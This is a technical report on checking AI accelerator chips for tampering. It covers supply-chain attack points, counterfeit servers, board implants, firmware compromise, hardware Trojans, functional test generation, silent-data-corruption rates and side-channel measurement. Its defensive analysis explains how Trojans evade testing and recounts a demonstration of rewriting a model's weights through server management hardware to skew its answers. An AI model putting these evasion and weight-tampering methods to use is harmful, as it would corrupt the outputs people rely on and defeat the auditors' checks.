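# Checking AI chips for tampering with functional tests and side-channel measurements

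## AI chips, their supply chain and the kinds of tampering

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Developers of large models run many thousands of these chips together, and the chips pass through several companies in different countries before anyone uses them. A buyer, a laboratory working for the buyer, or an inspector under some future AI treaty may want to check that the chips are genuine and that nobody changed them along the way. In this report, "auditor" means any of these.

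Concern about maliciously modified chips predates the current demand for AI chips. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, dates the first public discussion of such chips to 2005, when the US Department of Defense raised the issue.

### The parts of an accelerator

Data centres buy AI chips already mounted in modules. The compute die at the centre of each module is a piece of silicon a little larger than a postage stamp that carries the arithmetic circuits (some 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100). Stacks of memory beside the die hold the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and intermediate results. The die and memory share one package, a sealed housing with fine wiring between them. The package sits on a circuit board with voltage regulators and connectors. The board communicates with the server's ordinary processor, the host, usually over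 a link called PCI Express (PCIe).

An accelerator's security depends partly on where its memory sits. Many accelerators keep their main memory in separate chips, and Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that anyone who can probe the wires between the memory and the processor can read and change the traffic. Stacked memory inside the package leaves no such wires exposed, so some security analyses trust it as much as the processor die. That is reasonable if the attacker only handles the finished package, but not if the attacker is the firm that assembled it.

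AI servers also depend on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device to start and manage it. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and control the machine remotely. NVIDIA uses these controllers in its DGX H100 server, and its engineers warn that they often run third-party firmware outside the usual security monitoring, where a compromise can be difficult or even impossible to detect. Some servers also have a data processing unit, a chip that handles network and storage traffic. An auditor who tests only the compute die does not check the firmware, the management controller or the data processing unit.

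### From design to data centre

The designer's engineers describe the circuit in code, and software turns the code into a layout, a drawing of every layer of the chip. Chip companies also license ready-made blocks from outside vendors, and a single processor may combine blocks from several of them, as Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes. A disloyal employee or a malicious vendor could plant a circuit in the design before manufacturing begins, and every chip made from the resulting layout would contain it.

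The layout then goes to a foundry, which manufactures the chip. TSMC in Taiwan has mostly filled this role for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The foundry makes masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. Someone there could edit the layout before the masks are made, swapping one logic cell (a small standard circuit) for another or replacing the designer's inactive filler with working cells. A change to the masks affects every chip printed with them.

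A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests the dies and joins the good ones to memory from another manufacturer. Staff at this stage could substitute a die, pass off a low-grade part as a better one, or hide an extra die in the package. Board assemblers could solder on an extra component or load altered firmware. Server makers add the host, the management controller and perhaps a data processing unit, each with its own firmware and suppliers.

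Freight companies, warehouses, distributors and resellers handle the product next. They could not realistically change the circuits of a finished die, but they often hold the product for weeks and can open, swap or relabel it. Data centre technicians have the same physical access, and anyone with sufficient administrative rights can rewrite firmware remotely.

### Four kinds of tampering

The crudest kind of tampering is to counterfeit or relabel a part. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, as CFO Dive summarised it, a company in Southeast Asia had the real servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on, while thousands of non-working replicas took their place at inspections. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation that surveillance cameras filmed two people using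 a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers and labels onto the replicas, which later passed an audit by the US Department of Commerce. One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026, another denies the charges and the third is at large. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. The replicas were allegedly meant to hide where the real servers had gone, not to be used for computing. The inspectors were checking labels, and would have discovered the substitution if they had plugged in a single replica.

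An attacker can also add components to the board, leaving the genuine chips in place and attaching something to the wires around them, so the product still works. The link between accelerator and host is an obvious place to attach it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites a published attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU recovers an entire model from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

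Altered firmware may leave no physical trace. In 2019, the hardware security firm Eclypsium described how an attacker could exploit flaws in server management systems to implant code in the management controller's firmware. The code stays in place when the owner reinstalls the operating system or when a cloud company reassigns the server to another customer.

The remaining kind of tampering, and the hardest to find, is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once activated. Lee and colleagues list payloads that leak information, corrupt results or drain power until the device is useless. Researchers have also built Trojans specifically for neural-network chips.

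In one small example, University of Florida researchers hid a Trojan in a building block of an encryption circuit. According to Help Net Security, the added logic checks incoming data for a specific three-byte sequence. When that sequence arrives (the trigger), the circuit blinks one of the chip's status lights to reveal the secret key bit by bit (the payload). Until then, the chip behaves normally and the Trojan is called dormant.

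Three bytes can take 256 × 256 × 256 values, or about 16.8 million, so random data would set off this Trojan with a probability of about six in a hundred million per cycle. Help Net Security considers that low enough to escape routine testing, though a test that feeds the chip a billion random values a second would hit the trigger about sixty times a second. An attacker can easily use a longer trigger, and each extra byte divides the odds by 256. With eight bytes, the same test would need nearly six centuries on average. Even when the trigger fires, an auditor who only compares the encrypted output with the correct answer could miss the leak through the flickering light.

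### Threat models, references and error rates

The usefulness of a check depends on the threat model, a statement of whom the auditor suspects. Much research on accelerator security assumes that the manufacturer built the chip faithfully and that an attacker later tries to read its memory or measure its power consumption. Lee and colleagues treat hardware Trojans separately because Trojans break the assumption that the chip was built faithfully.

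An auditor who trusts the designer but not the foundry can assume the design file is clean and compare the finished chip with it. Puschner and colleagues use a model of this sort, in which the attacker is in the fabrication plant or in transport and every other step is free of Trojans. If the auditor instead suspects an assembler or a shipper, the die itself is presumably sound, and the auditor can compare the suspect unit with one obtained directly from the maker.

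Tampering is much harder to detect if the designer is untrusted, because the design file, the sample unit and the list of correct answers all come from the designer, and a Trojan in the original design would be present in every copy. In 2025, Chinese regulators voiced a suspicion of this kind about Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied it.

An auditor compares the suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip, design file or computer model that the auditor knows to be clean. No two chips match perfectly, even if both are clean. Tiny differences in the width of a wire or the thickness of a layer make one chip slightly faster than its neighbour on the same wafer, or make it use slightly more power. Engineers call this process variation, and it may affect a measurement more than a small Trojan does.

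An auditor must therefore set a threshold above which a discrepancy counts as suspicious, and will miss some tampered chips and flag some clean ones. The detection rate is the share of tampered chips that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean chips that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates.

These rates depend on whether one counts cells or chips. Puschner and colleagues simulated ten changes in each of four chips and searched for them in electron-microscope images. On the chip with the smallest features, they found seven of the ten altered cells. They also flagged 360 of nearly 1.5 million unaltered cells, about one in 4,000. All four chips produced some false flags, so an auditor who rejected any chip with a flagged cell, without re-examining that cell, would have rejected every clean chip of these types.

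### What is publicly known to have happened

The most famous case of hardware tampering may never have happened. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese government had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards to spy on more than 30 American organisations, including Apple and Amazon. The story drew on 17 sources, according to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*. Apple (2018) replied that it had investigated Bloomberg's claims repeatedly over the previous year and found no evidence for any of them. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had ever reported one. Amazon also denied the story. Bloomberg stood by it, and in 2021 reported that US intelligence had known about altered Supermicro servers for years and had kept quiet to study them.

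In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2018) thought the attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that there are easier and less conspicuous ways to put a backdoor into network equipment, and that if somebody had fitted malicious chips to motherboards in bulk, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. His point about photographs looks stronger now, because in the autumn of 2026 somebody did add spying hardware to a commercial product in some quantity, and pictures were circulating within days.

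Hardware wallets are pocket-sized devices that protect the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Attackers bought genuine wallets made by Ledger, fitted them with an implant and passed them back to resellers. On 9 October 2026, customers of CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia, began to report that someone had emptied their accounts. Ledger confirmed that the implant captures the 24-word recovery phrase during set-up and transmits it over the mobile network, according to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units* (2026). Anyone with the phrase can recreate the wallet elsewhere and spend its contents. By 18 November, Ledger was also investigating devices in Berlin and Dubai, according to The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026). The analytics firm Bitquery put the losses in Southeast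 Asia at about $102 million from 335 wallets, which Ledger has not confirmed.

Ledger found that the implant had left the wallet's security chip and operating system unmodified. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, bought one of the altered wallets in Malaysia and found a small circuit board under the screen. According to Karpelès in Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), the device arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Genuine Check, Ledger's own authenticity test. The test correctly identified the security chip as genuine, but it didn't check the added board. Karpelès thinks that opening the device is the only reliable way to find the implant.

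A rival manufacturer, Trezor, then asked customers of the same reseller to come forward. Forty-eight did, and Trezor confirmed implants in three devices, one through a laboratory examination and two from owners' photographs, according to Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor*. Again, the legitimate firmware and the security chip were untouched. The implant sat between the main board and the screen and began recording when a particular sequence of commands passed to the display. To avoid triggering the implant, Trezor changed the order of those commands in a firmware update, which does not alter the picture on the screen, according to a spokesperson in Protos' *Trezor cuts reseller network by 80% after finding more spy implants*. The update does not help owners whose recovery phrase the implant has already sent. Investigations in Germany and the United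 Arab Emirates were still open on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026).

Wallets are much simpler than AI servers, and a recovery phrase is far less data to steal than a model. But unlike the Supermicro affair, the case shows that attackers can alter genuine electronics between factory and customer, in several countries, and go unnoticed until the money disappears. The attackers were apparently an organised crime group with a few million dollars to spend, so the method does not require a state's resources.

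The nearest thing to an AI case is a demonstration by Eclypsium, described in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in October 2026. Its engineers changed a model's answers by tampering with the hardware around it, on a computing platform made by Nvidia. They greatly increased the probability that one model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attacker needs access to a network that reaches the server's data processing unit or its baseboard management controller, and certain security settings must be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and overwrite the machine's memory, including the model's weights. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

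Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protection blocks this route. Two outside experts found the work credible, though one, Joe FitzPatrick, considered it essentially the same as older attacks that reach memory directly. Both responses seem fair, since the technique is known and a well-configured server should resist it. But the attack did not require changing an accelerator's circuitry, so an auditor could certify every GPU in the building as genuine and the model could still give the attacker's answers.

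As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. Smith and Ingram include Trojans in GPUs and TPUs among the threats to AI systems, but they cite academic research, not an incident. A dormant Trojan produces no symptoms, so the absence of reports would suggest that there are none only if people had looked hard, with methods capable of finding one.

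Auditors have five approaches. A functional test feeds a chip inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Side-channel analysis measures physical traces of the chip's activity, such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, and looks for departures from a reference. Imaging involves delayering a sample of chips (removing their layers one at a time) and photographing each layer, which destroys the sample. Attestation relies on a cryptographically signed statement from the device about its identity and firmware, so it depends on the manufacturer's keys and supply records. Cross-checking gives the same work to chips from different sources and compares their answers, without assuming that any of the chips is trustworthy.

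## Functional tests, which run the chip and check its answers

A functional test needs no microscope or measuring probe, because any AI server can load numbers into its accelerators and read back the results. It leaves the chip intact and takes milliseconds to hours. An auditor can therefore test every chip in a data centre, which matters if the attacker altered only a few. In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues objected to delayering because it finds a Trojan only if the auditor happens to pick an altered chip, and because examining a single chip can take months.

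Functional tests also work well despite process variation, because clean chips of the same design give the same answer to the same calculation. If a Trojan changes that answer, the auditor will notice it as easily whether it has three or four gates or a million. Side-channel analysis detects large Trojans more easily than small ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues considered it better than functional testing for Trojans that occupy more than about 0.1% of a chip's area.

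Large operators already run such tests to find worn or defective hardware. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance such as firmware upgrades (Meta, 2025). A second Meta tool runs tests lasting a few milliseconds to a few seconds alongside the servers' normal work, and covers the fleet in days. An auditor with access to such a fleet would need new test inputs but little new equipment.

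A functional test finds a Trojan only if one of its inputs activates the trigger and the payload then changes an output that the auditor checks. Most research in this field is about how to activate the trigger.

### Factory tests and why they miss Trojans

Nobody can test a chip on every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion, and the output of a circuit with memory also depends on earlier inputs. Manufacturers therefore rely on fault models, which are simplified descriptions of how defects behave. In the stuck-at model, for example, one wire is permanently 0 or permanently 1. A circuit with a million wires has two million such faults, few enough to test for.

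Software called an automatic test-pattern generator uses the netlist, a record of every gate and connection in the design, to calculate a test input for each fault on the list. The input is one that would give a wrong output if the fault were present. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. To check whether its output is stuck at 0, the test must set both inputs to 1 and set the surrounding gates so that the result reaches a point where the tester can read it.

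Most gates sit deep inside the chip, so designers link the chip's flip-flops (one-bit memory cells that hold values between clock cycles) into long scan chains. The tester shifts a pattern of bits into a chain, lets the chip run for a cycle, and shifts the result out for comparison. The generator can then handle each block of logic between flip-flops separately, instead of the whole circuit at once.

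The list of faults comes from the designer's netlist, which doesn't include gates that a foundry added, so no pattern targets them. A Trojan may also change nothing until several conditions hold at once, whereas a wire that is stuck at 0 is stuck all the time, and one suitable pattern will reveal it. Nobody can list all the combinations of conditions an attacker might choose. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that c880, a benchmark circuit with only 451 gates, has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals and, counting the places where the payload could act, about 100 billion possible Trojans.

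In simulations of random Trojans in eight small benchmark circuits, conventional stuck-at test patterns activated 75% of the triggers that depended on two rarely active signals, but only 20% of those that depended on four. The patterns detected just 13% of the four-signal Trojans, because an activated Trojan can flip a value inside the circuit without the error reaching an output.

Factory tests are imperfect even against accidental defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, calls the stuck-at model grossly inaccurate. It cites an estimate that, for one class of defects, more than 90% of detections happen by luck, because the fault the pattern targets cannot explain them. Manufacturers also often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. An auditor can take longer,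 and Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built systems that run scan tests on chips already in service. But the maker writes the patterns and controls access to the scan chains, so an outside auditor would need the maker's help.

### Generating tests for rare triggers

An attacker who wants a Trojan to stay dormant will probably build its trigger from signals that seldom take a particular value. An auditor who has the netlist can look for the same signals. Chakraborty and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called MERO, for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence":

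1. Simulate the clean design on 100,000 random inputs and record how often each internal signal is 0 and how often it is 1. If a signal takes one of those values less than 20% of the time, count it as rare and call that value its rare value.
2. Take a large pool of random inputs, count how many rare signals each one sets to their rare values, and sort the pool with the highest counts first.
3. Go through the pool, flipping the bits of each input one at a time, and keep any flip that raises the count.
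4. Add the improved input to the test set if it activates a rare signal that still needs more activations. Stop when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times. The main experiments used N = 1,000.

The procedure doesn't need to know which signals the attacker combined. If the tests activate each rare signal many times, some combinations will occur by chance. Suppose that a trigger needs q independent signals to take their rare values together, and that these values have probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pq. A test set that activates the first signal N times contains about cN/p1 inputs, where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. Each input fires the trigger with probability p1 × p2 × … × pq, so the expected number of firings is

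S = c × N × p2 × p3 × … × pq

With N = 1,000, c = 1 and every probability equal to 0.2, a four-signal trigger fires eight times on average. An eight-signal trigger fires about 0.013 times on average, so the tests would almost certainly miss it.

On the eight benchmark circuits, which have between about 1,000 and 6,500 signals, MERO's tests exposed 94% of two-signal Trojans and 83% of four-signal Trojans. A set of 100,000 random inputs exposed 88% and 72%, respectively. MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 inputs, about 85% fewer. On three of the circuits, however, the random inputs exposed slightly more four-signal Trojans than MERO.

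MERO works poorly on larger designs. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which MERO activated only 0.2% of the triggers in a small MIPS processor. A later method, TARMAC, looks for groups of rare signals that a single input can activate together. This is much more efficient, because an input that activates 50 rare signals covers 230,300 different four-signal triggers.

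Gohil and colleagues searched for such groups with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their program starts from one rare signal and adds others. A solver checks whether any input could activate the whole group, and the reward is the square of the group's size, which favours large groups. The solver then computes one test input for each of the largest groups. Training took less than 12 hours per circuit. The researchers put 100 random four-signal Trojans in each circuit and counted how many triggers each method fired.

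| Circuit | Gates | Inputs, random and TARMAC | Triggers fired, random | Triggers fired, TARMAC | Inputs, reinforcement learning | Triggers fired, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 775 | 5,306 | 10% | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| c5315 | 2,307 | 8,066 | 37% | 61% | 1,585 | 99% |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 3,205 | 54% | 100% | 2,096 | 99% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | 9,357 | 10% | 73% | 5,910 | 85% |
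| s13207 | 1,801 | 9,659 | 3% | 80% | 9,600 | 80% |
| s15850 | 2,412 | 9,512 | 3% | 79% | 6,197 | 81% |
| s35932 | 4,736 | 3,083 | 99% | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 25,000 | 0% | 100% | 1,304 | 97% |

Test patterns from a commercial generator activated none of the triggers in the MIPS processor. Gohil and colleagues report that their test sets were on average 169 times shorter than those of earlier methods, but that average comes almost entirely from two circuits, c2670 and s35932. On the other five benchmark circuits, the reduction ranged from 1% to a factor of five. On the MIPS processor, TARMAC activated slightly more triggers than their method but needed 19 times as many inputs.

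These results are hard to carry over to an AI accelerator. The researchers chose narrow triggers of two or four signals, and *AdaTest* (2022), another reinforcement-learning generator, uses three, but an attacker could use twenty. Coverage held steady when Gohil and colleagues widened the triggers on one circuit, c6288, but that circuit has only 2,416 gates. Even the MIPS processor has perhaps 100,000 transistors, while an H100 has about 80 billion. *A comprehensive survey of physical and logic testing techniques* (Mukherjee, Rajendran and Chakraborty, 2022) concluded that no detection method based on automatic test patterns could yet be said to scale to industrial designs. Chakraborty is also the lead author of the MERO paper, so this conclusion comes partly from someone who helped develop such a method.

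MERO and its successors also require a clean netlist, which a chip's buyer rarely has. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without one for ordinary processors. The researchers simulated an open-source processor running standard benchmark programs and listed internal events that seldom occurred, such as an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address. A language model then wrote short programs to cause each event, revising them in response to compiler errors and simulation results. When the researchers ran these programs on two other processor designs, without using knowledge of their internals, the programs caused 83% of the rarest events in one and 85% in the other.

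That is a promising result for a black-box test, but Hasan and colleagues measured only whether the rare events occurred and did not show that a Trojan would then have produced a wrong output. They tested small processor cores in simulation. To use the method on an accelerator, an auditor would need an open design similar enough to share the accelerator's rare events. A trigger that depends on a particular data value, like the three-byte sequence in the University of Florida's Trojan, might not correspond to any rare event in the control logic.

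### How long random inputs take to fire a trigger

An auditor with no knowledge of the design can feed the chip random data. If each clock cycle has probability p of firing the trigger, the probability that it has not fired after n cycles is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. The auditor therefore needs about 3/p cycles for a 95% chance of firing the trigger, which is three times the average wait.

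If the trigger is a particular value of b bits, p is 1/2^b. The times below are for a chip that runs at 1 GHz, or a billion cycles a second.

| Length of trigger | Cycles for a 95% chance | Time on one chip | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 50 million | 0.05 seconds | Less than a microsecond |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10^19 | 1,750 years | 6 days |
| 128 bits | 1.0 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^22 years | 3 × 10^17 years |

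A large AI company could therefore search for a 64-bit trigger by taking its fleet out of service for a week. No fleet could find a 128-bit trigger this way, because even 100,000 chips would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

The calculation assumes that a fresh random value reaches the trigger in every cycle, that the payload immediately changes an output, and that the auditor checks every output. If the payload corrupts a single output and the auditor checks one output in a thousand, the search takes a thousand times as long. Recalculating every answer on a trusted computer takes as much work as the chips under test do. For matrix multiplication, Freivalds' check, which a later section explains, requires much less computation.

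Dividing the work among 100,000 chips helps only if they all contain the same Trojan, as they would if someone at the foundry had altered the masks. If the attacker altered a single chip, six days of testing that chip would have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of setting off a 64-bit trigger. The search could also be shorter than calculated if each of an accelerator's many identical arithmetic units has its own copy of the Trojan, because every cycle would then try proportionally more values.

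An attacker can defeat this search by making the trigger depend on a sequence. Hitting two particular 64-bit values in consecutive cycles is as hard as hitting one particular 128-bit value. A counter that advances each time a rare condition occurs also lengthens the search. Chakraborty and colleagues tested counters of up to 32 states on three circuits, using rare conditions that depended on two signals. MERO's tests exposed 94% of the Trojans that had no counter and 88% of those with a 32-state counter, but 32 states is very few for a real attacker to choose.

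Some triggers don't depend on the chip's inputs. Mukherjee and colleagues describe Trojans that start a counter when the chip starts and activate when the counter reaches its limit, after a delay long enough to outlast the tests. At 1 GHz, a 56-bit counter takes more than two years to fill, and the auditor can't speed it up by choosing different test data. MERO's designers also excluded analog triggers, which respond to physical conditions such as temperature. A later section covers these.

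Finally, a functional test can't detect a payload that only leaks data, like the flickering light in the University of Florida's example, because every output stays correct even when the trigger fires. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that even if an auditor could prove that a chip does everything in its specification, proving that it does nothing else would still be nearly impossible.

### Known-answer tests on accelerators

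Matrix multiplication, an accelerator's main work, is convenient to test. The auditor picks two matrices (tables of numbers), computes their product on a trusted machine, and compares it with the accelerator's answer, entry by entry. But accelerators round to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. The auditor must either fix the order of every operation, so that two clean chips agree on every bit, or tolerate small differences and risk missing a Trojan that makes only small changes.

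ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, runs an exact test of this kind when training produces invalid numbers and the standard diagnostics find nothing wrong. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how each machine loads a model with fixed weights, performs one training step on a fixed input and returns the result. The engineers compare the results bit by bit and remove any machine that gets a wrong one. Meta does something similar before a training job begins. Rabinovitsj's slides for the talk *Resilient AI* list checks that each server has the right number of working GPUs, can communicate, and completes a simple training run with a known result.

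Testers can also check identical chips against one another, without a stored answer. When ByteDance's other tests fail to find a fault, its engineers divide the machines into groups and have each group repeat a reduced version of the training job. They then regroup the same machines and run the reduced job again. In an example with 24 machines, numbered from 0, the first round uses six groups of four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 must be the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both groups. Wan and colleagues found that about 1.2% of failures across 19 large training jobs needed this procedure.

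Comparing identical chips works if the attacker altered only some of them. If all the chips came from the same altered masks, an input that activates the trigger on one would activate it on all of them, and they would all give the same wrong answer. The auditor can avoid this by computing the expected answers on a chip with a different design.

Repeating the same calculation helps engineers find an intermittent defect, which may not appear until the fiftieth run, but it doesn't make a trigger that depends on a data value any more likely to fire. An auditor looking for Trojans should therefore use new matrices each time. The auditor should also keep them secret, because an attacker who knew them in advance could choose a trigger that they would never fire.

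Counterfeits are much easier to expose. To check the memory size, the auditor writes a different value to every location and then reads them all back. If a 40-gigabyte module is labelled as having 80, either the writes fail or later values overwrite earlier ones. To check the speed, the auditor times a large matrix multiplication and a large memory transfer and compares the results with the manufacturer's figures. An attacker can change the model name that the firmware reports, but can't make a slower chip multiply as fast as a better one. Meta already runs small speed tests like these, which have identified hundreds of performance outliers. Meta treats the outliers as hardware faults and does not mention fakes, but a relabelled low-grade part should stand out too.

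### How many faulty chips pass factory tests

No Trojan has been confirmed in a deployed accelerator, so there is no record of how often factory tests miss them, but there is good evidence on how often they miss accidental defects. The most relevant defects cause silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without any error signal. As with a triggered Trojan that alters outputs, the only way to detect the error is to check the chip's answers.

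Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 per million computing chips in Google's data centres have a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. The industry's target is 100 to 500 per million. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Across 11 computing platforms, that rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer platforms were not clearly better than older ones. The researchers consider these numbers a lower bound because their own tests don't find every defect. Meta also reports a rate of about one device in a thousand, and Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, says Alibaba has disclosed a similar figure for ordinary processors.

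Defective chips give wrong answers only occasionally. Google's engineers inserted checks into thousands of training jobs on machine-learning accelerators. Among chips they knew to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output in about 1,100 hours of checking, so a test of a few hours could easily miss such a chip. On one widely used server platform, a few days of testing after installation found only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective. Later tests found 29%, investigating crashes and other suspicious events found 49%, and checks within users' software found the remaining 10%.

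More testing helps, but different tests find different faults. Meta (2022) reported that short tests on working servers could find 70% of the data corruption in its fleet within 15 days. Only longer tests on servers taken out of service could find the other 30%.

AI training exposes more of these faults, partly because it works the chips hard. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training workloads can activate defects in marginal chips that would probably pass a factory's stress tests. The paper cites reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

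The most detailed recent figures come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption, which it traced to 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, in line with Google's estimate for Gemini. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training.

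All of ByteDance's GPUs had passed strict stress tests before they entered service. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines with confirmed faults, the tests took hours and identified only two, or 25%. Earlier work at ByteDance had put the detection rate of such diagnostics at about 70%. The 25% figure is probably biased, because the initial screening had already removed the machines with obvious faults. But it is a fair guide to the detection rate an auditor would get by repeating the vendor's tests on chips that had already passed them.

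One of these faults behaved rather like a trigger, in that it caused errors only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. The GPU ran the same small training program 50 times and went wrong once, and engineers traced the fault to a matrix multiplication. On another GPU, errors came from the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same unit gave correct answers to the same inputs. In a third case, memory changed one bit of a stored number and the error-correction system did not report it.

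The errors also vary in form. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulation in which researchers injected faults into the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Some results became zero, infinity or an invalid number. When bits flipped, usually more than one did. Because the errors follow no single pattern, an auditor should compare complete answers.

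These studies don't give a detection rate for Trojans. Many defects depend on voltage, temperature or age, so an engineer has a fair chance of catching them by repeating a test under different conditions. A digital Trojan can work reliably at any normal voltage and temperature and still never activate during a test. But thousands of defects per million escaped the factory tests even though nobody designed them to, so an auditor has no reason to expect the same tests to do better against an attacker who may know what the tests contain.

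If one in a thousand accelerators silently corrupts data, a fleet of 100,000 untampered ones would contain about 100 that do, so an auditor should expect most failed tests to have an innocent cause. A later section covers how to tell a defect from sabotage.

Operators can also check a chip's answers during real work, which covers inputs that no test designer thought of. ByteDance's monitoring system did this with a 0.86% loss of performance. It compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice, and it uses checksums, which are totals that the system can calculate in two different ways. The repeated calculations found 12 of the 18 incidents, but they would be a poor defence against a Trojan. An intermittent defect is likely to spoil only one of the two runs, whereas a trigger that depends on the data would fire in both and produce matching wrong answers. A checksum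 could still reveal the error, unless the Trojan corrupted the checksum in the same way.

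## Side-channel analysis, which compares power, timing and emissions with a reference chip

A functional test finds a Trojan only if something activates its trigger. Side-channel analysis can work without activating it, because a dormant Trojan is still a physical circuit. Its transistors draw current, its connections slow the wires they touch, and its switching produces a magnetic field. An auditor who measures these effects might find a Trojan whose trigger no functional test would activate.

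A circuit that recognises a 128-bit trigger, which 100,000 chips could not find with random data, has to be connected to 128 wires. Each connection adds electrical load to the wire it monitors and so delays the signal, which *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the University of New Mexico (UNM), describes as an observer effect. The circuit is also partly active before the trigger arrives. An attacker might build it from sixteen eight-bit comparators, all feeding a final gate. With random data, each comparator finds a match about once in 256 cycles, or about four million times a second at 1 GHz, even if the final gate never fires.

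A payload that leaks data without changing any output still needs circuitry, which a side-channel measurement might detect. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan (2014) describe side-channel fingerprinting as the most effective way to detect Trojans in manufactured chips. They also designed a Trojan that evades this method while dormant by switching off its own power.

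### How auditors measure power, delay and emissions

A chip uses dynamic power when its transistors switch, and static power because current leaks through them even when they don't. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) gives the total as

P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + I × V

Here C is the capacitance that a switching gate charges, V is the supply voltage, Q is the charge that flows straight through a gate as it switches, f is the clock frequency, N is the amount of switching per cycle, and I is the leakage current. A Trojan adds to I whenever the chip is on, and to N when its own gates switch. Only the first term depends on the clock, so an auditor can separate the two terms by measuring at two clock speeds.

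Testers usually measure supply current by putting a small resistor, called a shunt, in the supply line and recording the voltage across it. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, did this for a small microcontroller with the ChipWhisperer-Lite, a low-cost capture board. The board's 10-bit converter distinguishes 1,024 levels, so one step is about 0.1% of its range. The microcontroller encrypts a block of data and signals when it starts, so that the recordings line up. Each recording has 5,000 samples, and the researchers keep the 3,000 around the encryption. An auditor with this equipment needs access to the supply line and a repeatable workload, but not the chip's design.

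Path delay is the time a signal takes to travel from one flip-flop to the next through the gates between them. To measure it, a tester applies two inputs in succession, so that a change travels along the path, and repeats this with shorter clock periods until the receiving flip-flop stores the old value. This requires precise control of the clock and a way to read the stored values. In *Practical measurements of data path delays for IP authentication & integrity verification*, Exurville, Fournier and colleagues shortened the clock period with a glitch-injection tool and measured the delay for each bit of an encryption circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user can reconfigure.

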